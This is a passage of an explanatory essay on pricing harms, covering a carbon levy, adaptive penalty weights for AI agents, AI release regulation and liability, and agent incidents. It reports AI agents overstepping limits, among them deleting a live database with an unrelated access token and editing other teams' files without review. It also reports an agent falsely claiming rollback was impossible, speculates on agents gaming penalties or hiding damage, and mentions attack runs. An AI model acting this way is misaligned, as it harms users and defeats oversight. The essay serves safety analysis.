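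Those exemptions weaken the argument that emissions fall where cutting them is cheapest, because that argument holds only among emitters who face the same charge. The levy doesn't cover petrol or diesel either, although importers of motor fuel have to offset part of the emissions. In 2013, emissions from motor fuels were 12 per cent above their 1990 level, while weather-corrected emissions from heating fuels were 19 per cent below it. Some cuts in transport may have been cheaper than the cuts households made in heating.

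The adjustments have now stopped. The *Federal Act of 23 December 2011 on the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* allowed a maximum of 120 francs, which the levy reached in 2022. Voters had rejected a revised law in June 2021, according to BAFU's *Emissionen von Treibhausgasen nach CO2-Gesetz und Übereinkommen von Paris* (2023). That law would have allowed up to 210 francs. Current legislation provides for no further increase (FOEN, *CO2 statistics*, updated July 2025). A government that limits both the charge and the pollution may be unable to keep to both limits. At the 2021 exchange rate, 120 francs was about $130, below the EPA's central estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, but the Swiss rule never used such an estimate.

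### Letting experience set λ

In an appendix, Baumol and Oates prove their least-cost result with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard mathematical tool for finding the best choice under a limit. The multiplier, λ, is how much money society would save if the limit were one tonne looser. They show that firms facing a tax of λ per tonne satisfy the conditions for meeting the limit at the lowest total cost.

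An AI agent's penalty weight can play the same role. Suppose a designer wants the agent to earn as much reward as possible while its average loss stays at or below a ceiling c, where the loss is 1 for a harmful act and 0 for a harmless one. The multiplier turns this into a single sum to maximise:

reward − λ·(loss − c)

Since c is a fixed number, the agent behaves as if it paid λ for each harmful act. Designers of impact penalties usually had to find λ by hand, within a range that was sometimes narrow. Here the designer chooses c and adjusts λ after each act:

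λ(next) = max(0, λ + η·(loss − c))

The step size, η, controls how quickly λ changes. Suppose an office robot makes deliveries, a supervisor marks each trip as harmful or harmless, and the designer sets the ceiling at 5 per cent and η at 0.1. A harmful trip raises λ by 0.1 × 0.95, or 0.095. A harmless trip lowers it by 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. Nineteen harmless trips therefore cancel one harmful trip, so λ holds steady when one trip in twenty is harmful. If harmful trips are more frequent than that, λ rises and the robot becomes more cautious.

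A short calculation gives a limit on the total harm. Suppose λ starts at 0 and the robot does no harm whenever λ is above 2. A harmful trip can then happen only when λ is 2 or less, so λ never exceeds 2.095. Each harmful trip adds 0.1 to λ, and every trip, harmful or not, takes off at most 0.005. The number of harmful trips therefore can't exceed 20.95 plus 5 per cent of all trips:

| Trips so far | Most harmful trips possible | Share |
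|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 70 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 520 | 5.2% |

These limits on harm hold for any deliveries in any order, even if somebody chose them to cause as much trouble as possible. The danger is in the early trips, because λ has to rise before the robot takes care. If λ starts at 2 instead, the limit falls to 5 harmful trips in the first hundred, but the robot may refuse useful work for a long time, because it takes 200 harmless trips to lower λ by 1.

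Overman and Bayati adjust their penalty in this way using conformal decision theory, a framework that Lekeufack and colleagues introduced in 2024. Its guarantee has the same form as the one for the robot. The guarantee requires no assumption about how likely different situations are, but the agent must become safe once λ is high enough. Overman and Bayati meet this condition by having the agent fall back on its cautious alternative, so the guarantee depends on how safe that alternative is. In text-based games that offer players chances to behave unethically, their method substantially reduced violations while preserving the agent's reward, and kept the violation rate close to the chosen target.

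Their version of the rule leaves out the max, so λ can become negative. If the robot started at λ = 0 and made a thousand harmless trips, λ would fall to −5. The robot would then be rewarded for doing harm, and would have to make 53 harmful trips in a row before λ became positive. With the max, λ stops at zero, and further harmless trips don't let the robot do more harm later. The long-run limit on harm holds in both versions.

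### When λ is right and the measure is wrong

Adjusting λ can't repair a bad deviation measure. The chemical plant whose penalty counts every kilogram of waste equally ran the poisonous process A at any λ below 10 and stood idle above that. Suppose its designer sets a ceiling of one toxic day in twenty and adjusts λ with η at 0.1. If λ starts at zero, the plant releases poison for 106 days before λ passes 10. It then settles into a cycle of one toxic day and nineteen idle days. This cycle meets the ceiling exactly but loses 1 a day on average, while process C, worth 130 a day to everyone together, goes unused.

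A measure with the correct weight for each substance does better, but the ceiling still causes a problem. λ now settles between about 0.08 and 0.18, and the plant runs the harmless process B for nineteen days and A on the twentieth. This averages 84.5 a day, compared with 90 for B alone. At the correct λ of 1, the plant would run C every day. While harm is below the ceiling, λ keeps falling until releasing poison becomes worthwhile again, so the ceiling acts as an allowance, which the plant uses up. The ceiling also gives the plant no reason to prefer C, because a limit on harm doesn't reward a benefit.

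The low λ is a warning sign that the designer could set a much stricter ceiling, because the plant will cause harm to gain as little as a tenth of the harm's value. A city might likewise tighten a standard that proved cheap to meet. Another remedy is to let λ rise but not fall. The Swiss Ordinance listed only increases, so the levy would not have dropped for households that had already cut their emissions below a threshold. Under such a rule, every false alarm would permanently raise λ for an AI agent, which might eventually stop working.

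### Harms that are late, hidden or rare

The rule responds only to harms that somebody has noticed. If the supervisor learns of a broken vase a hundred trips late, the rule at first counts that trip as harmless, and λ can fall by up to 0.5 before the report arrives. The robot may meanwhile have broken more vases, and the reports will come in together and push λ too high. If the supervisor never learns of half the harm, the recorded rate settles at 5 per cent while the true rate is 10 per cent.

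An agent that understands the rule could exploit it. Baumol and Oates assume that each firm treats the tax rate as beyond its control, and they refer readers elsewhere for the problems that arise when a firm considers its own effect on the rate. One large polluter might cut its emissions just before the annual measurement to keep the charge down. A single AI agent has even more influence, since nobody else's behaviour affects its λ. It could behave well for nineteen trips to make room for a profitable harmful one, or hide the damage so that λ never rises.

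Somebody also has to choose the ceiling and decide what counts towards it. If losses can only be 0 or 1, a scratched table and a burned-down office count the same. The designer can use fractions, such as 0.001 for the scratch and 1 for the fire, but then a thousand scratches count as much as one fire. The people at risk may want a lower ceiling than the people who benefit from the deliveries, and the rule doesn't provide a way to settle that disagreement.

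This method works worst for rare catastrophes. Suppose the designer allows one catastrophe in a million acts and keeps η at 0.1. λ stays at zero until the first catastrophe, and about twenty more could follow before λ reached 2. With a much larger η, the agent would stop after the first catastrophe, but the rule would not prevent that one. Starting with a high λ only postpones the danger. The agent avoids the risk at first, but λ slowly falls while nothing goes wrong, until the agent is willing to take it. The agent's clean record comes from its cautious period, so it is poor evidence of what will happen once the agent takes risks.

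A designer can partly get around this by counting near misses. The tanker that nearly hit the rocks after leaving Valdez spilled no oil, so a rule that counted only spills would have treated that voyage as a reason to lower the charge. Counting it as a fraction of a disaster lets the charge rise before a spill happens, but the designer then has to estimate how often such a near miss becomes a spill and how bad the spill would be.

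## Taxes and liability for releasing an AI system

A charge that rises after each harm works best when harms are small and frequent. But a company that releases an AI system to the public may affect millions of people with one decision, before anyone has a record of harm to learn from. A government can tax the release in advance, make the company pay for harm afterwards, or decide whether to allow the release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) compares these policies in an economic model.

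### When the developer is more optimistic

The model has one developer, a population of households and two periods, which stand for the short run and the long run. In the first period the developer sells its system to as many households as it likes. In the second it can either sell to everyone or withdraw the system. Each user benefits but also does some harm to other people, for example by spreading false information.

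Nobody knows how large this harm is. The developer and society estimate it differently, and the developer's estimate is never higher than society's. Guerreiro and his co-authors treat this as honest disagreement. They cite three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton think such fears are overblown.

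Suppose each user gains £10 from the system and the developer can charge the full £10. Society expects each user to do £12 of harm to others, so it expects to lose £2 per user. The developer expects only £4 of harm. If the government makes the developer pay for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay £4 and keep £6, so it releases the system. If it had shared society's estimate, it would have expected to lose £2 per user and would not have released the system. In the model, charging for the harm that occurs produces the best result whenever society and the developer agree about the risk.

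The final bill is correct even when they disagree. If the harm turns out to be £12, the developer pays £12 and regrets the release. But the charge has to influence the decision to release, which the developer makes before it receives the bill.

A higher rate doesn't solve this. If the rate were three times the harm, the developer in the example would expect to pay £12 and would not release its product. But a developer whose product did £4 of harm by both its own estimate and society's would also expect to pay £12, and would abandon a product worth £6 per user to everyone together. No multiple would deter a developer that expected no harm.

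Charging for realised harm lets companies rely on their own estimates of the risk. This was an advantage with oil tankers, but it is a weakness if an AI developer is merely more optimistic than everyone else. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that such charges work well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides mostly agree.

### A tax on expected harm

The regulator could instead tax each sale by the harm that it expects. At £12 per user, the developer loses £2 on every sale whatever it believes, so it doesn't release the system to everyone. (If the developer suffers some of the harm itself, the tax needs a correction for its beliefs about that part. The example assumes that it suffers none.)

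The tax controls tests less well. Suppose the true harm is either £2 or £22 per user. Society thinks these are equally likely, which gives its average of £12. The developer gives the higher figure only a 10 per cent chance, which gives its average of £4. Beta testing, or selling to a limited group first, may reveal which figure is correct. If the harm is £2, the regulator cuts the tax to £2 and a full release earns £8 per user.

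With a million potential users, society values a conclusive result at half of £8 million, or £4 million. The developer values it at £7.2 million because it is 90 per cent sure that the result will be good. Each tester costs the developer £2, which equals society's expected loss per tester. The developer therefore faces the right cost per tester but overestimates the value of the test, so it tests on too many people.

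Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a test on μ people produces information with a probability of

(μ/κ)^α

where κ is the number of testers needed to be certain of a result, and α, between 0 and 1, is lower when the first few testers teach more. The best number of testers is then

μ = κ · (α·Λ·N/κ)^(1/(1−α))

or κ, if the formula gives more than that. N is the number of potential users, and Λ is the expected value of a conclusive result per potential user, divided by the expected loss per tester. If the two periods count equally, Λ is 4/2 = 2 for society and 7.2/2 = 3.6 for the developer. With α at 0.1 and κ at one million, society wants a test on about 167,000 people and the developer wants 321,000. The extra testers raise the chance of a result from 84 to 89 per cent. By society's estimates, this is worth £226,000 but costs £308,000.

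The regulator could correct this with a further charge on testing, equal to £3.2 million (the gap between the two valuations) multiplied by the chance of a result. To calculate the charge, the regulator has to know what the developer believes. If the regulator asks, the developer has a reason to pretend to be more pessimistic than it is, because that narrows the gap and lowers the charge. A single rate for all developers would have to be based on an average belief, so some would still test too much and others too little.

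### Approval in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues propose limits on sales instead. In the first stage, the regulator allows a full release if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Otherwise, it allows a test on at most 167,000 people, the number the formula gives for society's beliefs. Every developer in the model wants to test on at least that many, so the limit determines the size of the test. In the second stage, the regulator uses the result to either allow a full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. If the test is inconclusive, the expected harm is still £12 and the system stays off the market.

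The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's beliefs at either stage. A tax could achieve the same thing if it confiscated all the developer's revenue whenever the test was the wrong size. The result therefore favours limits over a tax with a single rate per user, but not over every possible tax.

In the example, the policies give these totals over both periods, in millions of pounds:

| Policy | People using it in the first period | Expected total if society is right | Expected total if the developer is right |
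|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 1,000,000 | −4.0 | 12.0 |
| Charge for realised harm | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 13.2 |
| Tax on expected harm | 321,000 | 2.9 | 8.4 |
| Two-stage approval | 167,000 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If society is right, approval does best, but it beats the tax on expected harm by only £82,000. The charge for realised harm does worse because the whole population uses the system before anyone knows whether it is safe. It still does much better than no charge, because a developer facing the charge will withdraw the system after learning that it causes £22 of harm per user.

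This assumes that the developer can pay. Suppose it can never pay more than its revenue of £10 per user. If the harm is £22, it pays only £10, so even a developer that shares society's beliefs expects to pay £6 and releases the system. The tax on expected harm is also less effective, since it can collect only £10 of the £12. Testers then cost the developer nothing, so it tests on as many people as could add any information. Approval avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the developer's ability to pay.

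Users may also misjudge the harm to themselves. If each user loses £3 in ways they don't notice, such as a poorer memory from relying on a chatbot, the developer can still charge £10 for something worth £7. Economists call this kind of harm an internality. A charge that covers only harm to other people omits internalities, but a regulator deciding whether to approve the system can take them into account.

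### What the regulator has to know

To apply the rule, the regulator does not need to know the developer's beliefs, but it does need estimates of how much users gain, how much harm the system does, how quickly a test produces information and how much the long run matters. A charge for realised harm requires only measuring the harm after it happens. In the model, the regulator could infer users' gain from the price, because the developer charges them all that the system is worth to them, but real developers often charge much less, or nothing.

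Some of these estimates can be rough, because any estimate of harm above £10 leads the regulator to refuse an immediate full release. The size of the test is more sensitive to the estimates. If the regulator thought the chance of the higher harm was 70 per cent instead of 50, it would allow only 28,000 testers.

A test can also miss important harms. If one user in a million would try to make a weapon with the system, a random group of 167,000 users has about an 85 per cent chance of including none of them. Other harms, such as effects on an election, may appear only once a large part of the population uses the system.

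The paper's claim that approval is optimal also depends on whose beliefs are correct. The 2026 version explicitly judges welfare by the planner's beliefs. In the example, approval gains about £1 million compared with a charge for realised harm if society is right, but loses £6.2 million if the developer is right. Approval is therefore the better choice only for someone at least 86 per cent confident in society's estimate.

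That threshold is so high because the developer can undo a bad release. If people who have the system keep using it whatever the test finds, a mistaken full release does harm in both periods, and the threshold falls to about 45 per cent. The figures are invented, but disagreement alone is a weak argument for approval. The argument becomes much stronger when a release is hard to reverse, such as when a developer publishes a system for anyone to download. If a release cannot be reversed at all, testing has no value in the model, and the regulator allows or forbids the release at the start.

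Developers profit from releases, which is a reason to distrust their optimism. But they also know their own systems, and regulators may worry more about visible accidents than about delayed or lost benefits. Guerreiro and colleagues mention the risk that large firms will influence the rules in their own favour. The model leaves out developers who are more worried than the regulator, though the rule would not force them to sell.

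In an earlier version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) assumed that the developer suffered from its system like any other household. The newer version also allows for a developer that suffers nothing and therefore tests only if required to. The two cases are similar because, among a million households, one household's share of £12 is about a thousandth of a penny, far too little to discourage a £10 sale.

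However, some developers test voluntarily. The 2026 version cites Project Glasswing, announced that April, in which the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model while it learned about the risks. Concern for its reputation, fear of lawsuits or worry about the harm itself may explain the restriction better than a household's share of the damage. The case is evidence that a developer may limit a release without being told to, but not that it will choose the same limit society would.

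### What a court must establish

Guerreiro and colleagues contrast Europe, which has moved towards bans and testing before release, with the United States, which relies more on courts after harm occurs. Courts in both places have to answer several questions before making a developer pay.

A court first needs to know whether the system caused the harm. A victim of fraud may have the email but be unable to tell whether a person or a model wrote it, or which company made the model. The court also needs a baseline, since the fraud might have succeeded without AI. Suppose an AI system raises the success rate of fraudulent emails from 2 to 3 per cent. A third of the successful frauds would not have happened without it, but no victim can show that theirs was probably one of them. If courts award full damages only when the system was more likely than not the cause, the developer pays nothing. If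 the success rate rises to 5 per cent instead, every victim can meet the test, and the developer pays for all the frauds, including the two-fifths that would have happened anyway.

The court then has to estimate the loss in money, which may be as hard as valuing a damaged coastline after an oil spill. In the newer version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues say that the difficulty of measuring harm and linking it to a particular model strengthens the case for acting before release.

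The law also limits which losses count. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes companies liable for defective products and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products marketed from 9 December 2026, because the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the original "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states must also put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

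The directive compensates for:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes;
- the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes.

The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) notes that the directive covers damage to natural persons, which excludes companies. A family could claim if a defective AI system erased its photographs. If an AI agent deleted a firm's customer database, the firm would have to rely on its contract or another law. An illustrator who lost work to an image generator, or a voter misled by false news, would have no claim under the directive for that harm alone.

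Within those limits, the directive makes defects and causation easier to prove. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, as long as the claimant shows that this is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise. This helps an injured person who can't inspect a model, but not people whose losses the directive doesn't cover.

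American courts, like the approval regulator, often need some idea of a product's benefits. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that influential guidance for judges, published in 1998, moved cases about a product's design towards comparing its risks with its usefulness. This is closer to negligence than to strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took care. A developer whose design passes the test doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so liability gives it no reason to sell to fewer people.

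### Harms too large to pay for, and who should pay

A developer can't pay for a catastrophe that bankrupts it or stops the courts from working. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Suppose an accident does £1 million of harm but had one chance in a thousand of doing £10 billion. The court could add £10 million for that risk. Developers would then have a reason to prevent catastrophes they could never pay for. But the court, like the designer who counts near misses, has to estimate how likely the catastrophe was.

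Erdil (2024), in *Liability regimes for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks which party should be liable when several could have prevented a harm. His example is a school shooting, where the law could hold the shooter, the shop that sold the gun or the manufacturer liable. If everyone can bargain easily and pay what they owe, the choice matters little, because the parties can shift the cost through prices and contracts. But a shooter can't pay for a dozen deaths. If the shop is liable, it will raise its prices or refuse to sell to risky customers.

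For AI, this suggests charging users for harms small enough for them to afford and developers for larger ones. This split works poorly for a model that anyone can download for free, because the developer has no sale price to raise and can't choose its customers.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

In the discussion of Erdil's post, one participant objected that a price on visible harms can do more damage than no price. If an activity's harms are easy to count but its benefits are larger and almost impossible to count, charging for the harms discourages something valuable. The participant's example was gun ownership that deters crime, since no one can count the people who weren't murdered as a result.

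Suppose an AI system is worth £10 to each user. Per user, it also does £12 of harm that courts can measure and brings £9 of benefits to people who never pay for it, perhaps because users pass on what they learn. The net gain is £7 per user. A developer that receives £10 and pays £12 will withdraw the system, and that gain will be lost. A corrective price can therefore suppress good changes, as an impact penalty does, if the developer must pay for the harms but receives nothing for the wider benefits.

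A second participant accepted the argument for cases like this one, but denied that it makes pricing only some effects a bad idea in general. Unpriced effects, this participant argued, may be small, and may be harmful as often as they are beneficial. Where there is good reason to expect a large unpriced benefit, the government should estimate it and pay for it. The second participant also expected many of AI's benefits to come as new products, which people do pay for. The first participant wasn't persuaded, and answered that hard-to-see effects will always look small to someone who counts only the visible ones.

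As a general rule, the reply is the stronger argument. As with carbon, the best charge under uncertainty is the average of what the harm might be. If hidden benefits and hidden harms balance on average, charging for the visible harm is still the best guess. The objection needs evidence that a particular system's hidden effects are mostly good. AI plausibly has hidden effects of both kinds, since the European directive leaves out political manipulation and lost livelihoods as well as free benefits. According to the reply, governments may indeed have little incentive to find the right numbers, but this matters less as the possible harm grows.

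### What current tax proposals would measure

Most proposals for taxing AI don't try to measure the harm from releasing a system. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a July survey, give three reasons for such taxes: to discourage harmful activity, to redistribute gains and losses, and to pay for regulators. The American proposals and measures that they describe mostly concern the companies' wealth or their data centres, the buildings that house their computers:

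| Proposal or measure | What it measures | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time tax, payable in stock | Ownership of large AI companies | Starting a public wealth fund |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology firms | Helping workers, infrastructure and the environment |
| A data-centre tax approved by Virginia lawmakers | Electricity use | Charging for the use of power |
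| Ohio's electricity tariff for large data centres | Capacity reserved in advance | Protecting other customers from the cost of unused capacity |

The Ohio tariff, a price rather than a tax, is the charge most closely matched to a particular harm. An electricity company that builds for a data centre's expected demand may have to recover the cost from households if the demand never appears. Large data centres must therefore pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A charge on electricity used would reward efficiency but would not discourage companies from reserving capacity and leaving it idle.

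Utilities already measure electricity and water. Separating out the part used for AI is harder because the same building may also run a search engine whose results later help to train a model. Harm to writers and artists is even harder to measure. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing something countable, such as the number of training examples that people rather than machines produced, with credits for companies that pay creators. A credit based on the total paid may lead to a few large licensing deals, while one based on the number of people paid may lead to many tiny payments.

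Some proposals would tax computing power or tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. These taxes work much like the chemical plant's penalty on mass, though they are easy to describe as corrective. A thousand tokens of a chemistry lesson would be taxed the same as a thousand tokens of a fraudulent email. A higher rate would reduce both without favoring the lesson over the fraud.

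Faivre and Cen recognise that a tax based on a poor measure can be too high for harmless activity and too low for harmful activity. They suggest that a government unsure of the harm could deliberately set a low rate and still collect revenue. They also think taxes may be unsuitable for violations of rights, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

A tax based on a poor measure of harm can still raise money to improve that measure. Guerreiro and colleagues wrote in 2025 that testing and approval on a global scale would need large public investment in computing and expertise. In the United States, a tax might also be easier to pass than a new approval system, because Congress can adopt major tax laws by a simple majority, while other bills often need 60 votes in the Senate.

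## AI agents working in live computer systems

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which it uses to edit files, send messages and run commands on real computers. A regulator decides once whether to allow an AI system onto the market, but an agent can make hundreds of smaller decisions in an hour, each with its own side effects.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, working in staging, a copy of the system kept for testing. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that when some login details didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted his data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and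 sent a single request, which deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

On Saturday morning people came to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of their reservations because three months of bookings were missing. Crane restored an old backup, contacted lawyers, and spent the day helping firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, who announced the recovery on Sunday. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen.

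A damages bill would have to include lost rentals, staff time spent on emergency work, and the time customers spent waiting at the desk. Neither Crane nor Leib gives a total. A bill written on Saturday would also have included three months of lost records, while one written by Monday would have covered only the disruption and the repair work.

A court would then have to decide each party's share of the damages. Crane blamed Cursor, and he blamed Railway because a token he had created to manage web addresses could also delete data. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions, though he admitted that the request had gone through an old route that lacked the usual delay on deletions. The rental firms had no part in any of these choices, and as businesses they would get no compensation under the European product-liability directive.

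A price might not have stopped the agent. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits the facts. Suppose deleting live data does £100,000 of harm and the quick fix is worth £50. An agent that has to pay for the harm will hold back only if it thinks the chance of deleting live data is above 1 in 2,000. If it puts the chance lower, it will delete the volume and pay for any harm afterwards, like the developer who is too optimistic about its own product.

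A penalty based on how much live data the agent expected to destroy would have failed for the same reason. But a penalty on irreversible actions might have worked. Railway's programming interface (API) deleted volumes immediately, with no way to undo it, so deleting even a volume that really was for testing would have counted as irreversible. The designer would have needed to know only this about Railway's software, and nothing about car rental. Deletions made through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, and Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

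### Counting the losses

In a similar accident nine months earlier, in July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin during a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*, the agent also wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covers database changes, and Vanlightly says Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back.

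SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive offered Lemkin a refund. The size of a refund depends on what the customer paid for the tool, which could be a tiny fraction of the harm or exceed it.

The harm from these accidents depends heavily on whether another copy exists. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages...* describes a law professor who asked Claude to update page numbers and lost his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, which he recovered from Dropbox. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the makers of a Swedish reality series lost the finished edit and their backup failed. Hundreds of people must now re-edit the season from the raw footage, and the premiere has moved from 22 November to some time in 2027.

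The editors' extra wages give a fairly good estimate of part of that loss, much as the cost of creating new marsh does after an oil spill. But nobody has established that an AI agent caused the loss. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources blamed an agent, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. A claim for damages would first have to establish the cause.

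### Favours at an absent team's expense

Agents can also do harm through small changes that look helpful. Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (*The Helpful Agent Problem*, 2026) put pairs of language-model agents to work on shared software. Each agent owned some of the files and could edit only those. If it needed a change to somebody else's file, it was supposed to ask a reviewer.

After two practice tasks, the reviewer stopped answering. This left one agent, the requester, stuck, because all its tasks needed changes to files belonging to the other agent, the helper. The helper could finish its own work alone. It had permission to edit the files the requester needed changed, but its instructions required changes for other people to go through the reviewer. Choudhury and her co-authors call it a favour when the helper makes the change anyway. The helper earned nothing by it, and since the roles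 never switched during a run, it couldn't expect a favour in return.

Other teams' programs use the same files, and those teams have no agent present. In some tasks, which the researchers call traps, the obvious change breaks an absent team's program, although a safe alternative exists. For example, a requester needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but a shared setting limits everyone to 100. If the helper raises the shared limit, it changes how every team's program behaves. It could instead add a separate limit for the requester. The tests the agents can run still pass after the harmful change, so the agents don't see the damage.

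Across four models, 58.8 per cent of runs included at least one favour, and 43.7 per cent of the favours in traps did harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did almost no harmful favours, while up to three-quarters of Gemini 3.7 Flash's favours in traps were harmful.

#### A charge and an explanation

The researchers then tried to reduce the harm, testing only GPT-6-Luna. Each condition had 20 runs of ten traps. Normally an agent scored 10 points for every hidden test that its own work passed. To add a penalty, the researchers also ran the absent teams' tests after each task and took 10 points from both agents for every failure. They showed the agents a running record of these losses. They did not retrain the model, so the penalty existed only in its instructions and score reports.

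Two other conditions gave the agents information without taking points. "Raw" feedback listed the failed tests, the error messages, and the shared files whose changes had caused them. "Causal" feedback also identified the exact item in the file and confirmed that restoring it made the test pass. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Harmful share of favours | Harmful favours | Safe favours | Requester's success |
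|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or feedback | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 | 70.5% |
| Raw feedback | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 | 83.0% |
| Causal feedback | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 | 83.5% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, and the number of safe ones rose by 20. So although agents helped less often, much of the improvement came from better help. In one task about numbering partner codes, the unpenalized helper changed a shared function for every program that used it, while the penalized helper added an optional setting that left everyone else's codes unchanged.

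The penalty also discouraged some harmless help. One requester needed its logs kept for a year instead of 30 days. Without the penalty, the helper added an exception for that requester, which hurt nobody. With the penalty, the helper approved the same exception but didn't edit the file, and the requester kept asking a reviewer who never replied.

To apply this penalty, the researchers needed tests that covered what each absent team relied on. A team that had written no tests would not have been protected. The researchers also needed a baseline, which was easy to get because every task began with a clean copy of the software that passed those tests. They didn't need to determine blame, since the penalty applied to both agents. Choudhury and colleagues call this a side-effect penalty, but it works more like damages than like an impact penalty, because it applies to broken programs and not to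 harmless changes.

An impact penalty based on the amount of code edited would not have needed such tests, but it would probably have encouraged the wrong changes, because raising the shared limit alters only one number, while the safe version needs a new setting and a change to the program that reads it.

Setting the rate at 10 points is also a judgement that a failure in another team's program is as bad as failing one of the agent's own tests. That rate might be reasonable for a badly formatted report and far too low for a failure in a payment system.

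Under the charge, the helpers still did favours in 70.5 per cent of tasks. A favour could never earn a helper points and might now lose it some, so a helper that only maximised its score would have stopped doing favours altogether. The agents therefore didn't respond to the charge as a firm responds to a tax. When an agent is trained on a reward, a designer can at least calculate the best-scoring behaviour, but the effect of a charge written into a prompt has to be found by running the agent.

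The feedback reduced harm about as much as the penalty did, and helpers did more favours than before. This is probably because the feedback showed them what to do differently. The penalty record might show a loss of 20 points for two failed tests without naming the tests or the file. A helper that knows only this may avoid shared files. If it learns that inserting an item into the middle of a list changed the code number of every later item, it can add the next item at the end.

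The study didn't fully separate the effect of prices from that of information. The penalty came with some information about past harm, and the feedback came with an instruction to take other teams' failures into account. The study didn't test a charge together with a full explanation. With one model and 20 runs in each condition, the gap between 34 and 36 harmful favours is too small to support a conclusion. The researchers also announced the penalty before the first task, while agents could get feedback about harm only after a change had caused it.

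Keeping the reviewer available did better than either. In a smaller comparison that mixed traps with harmless tasks, favours fell from 54 per cent of tasks to none, and the requester's success rose from 54 to 93 per cent. A rule that agents should edit only what their own tasks require also eliminated favours. The rule needs no information about harm, but it also forbids safe help, and when the reviewer was away it left requesters unable to do their work.

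In such a test, harm is a failed check, but real incidents don't come with a complete set of checks. Choudhury and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of the July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as an example of unforeseen harm from agents acting together, though they do not estimate anyone's losses.

### Labels for what can be undone

Instead of estimating harm, a company can ask whether it could reverse what an agent is about to do. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five labels for agents' actions:

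| Class | Meaning | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put everything back as it was | Act, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
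| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone |

An action counts as restorable only if somebody has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, with help from AI systems. They put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4. A company using the labels can lower one if it gives a reason, for example that it saves a copy of each file before the agent edits it, but it can't lower the label on an action that discloses information. Any tool with neither a label nor a trusted description from its maker counts as R4, which works like a very high default rate.

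The labels are still uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample and settled on a class for 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. Only 75 of these classes matched the original labels, while 67 were stricter and six were looser. Some disagreements were about whether an outsider might see a change, or who would have to carry out the recovery. The paper acknowledges that a co-author approving suggestions in batches isn't an independent check. Even so, a match of about half suggests that whether an action can be undone is less obvious than it seems.

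The software passed all 738 checks of whether it follows its own rules, but those checks can't establish that the rules are right. Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where their system would have stopped to ask a person. Some runs included attempts to trick the agent into harmful actions. Their system would have asked before all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could link to a particular action, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing would have asked before 18. Their system would have asked before the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data.

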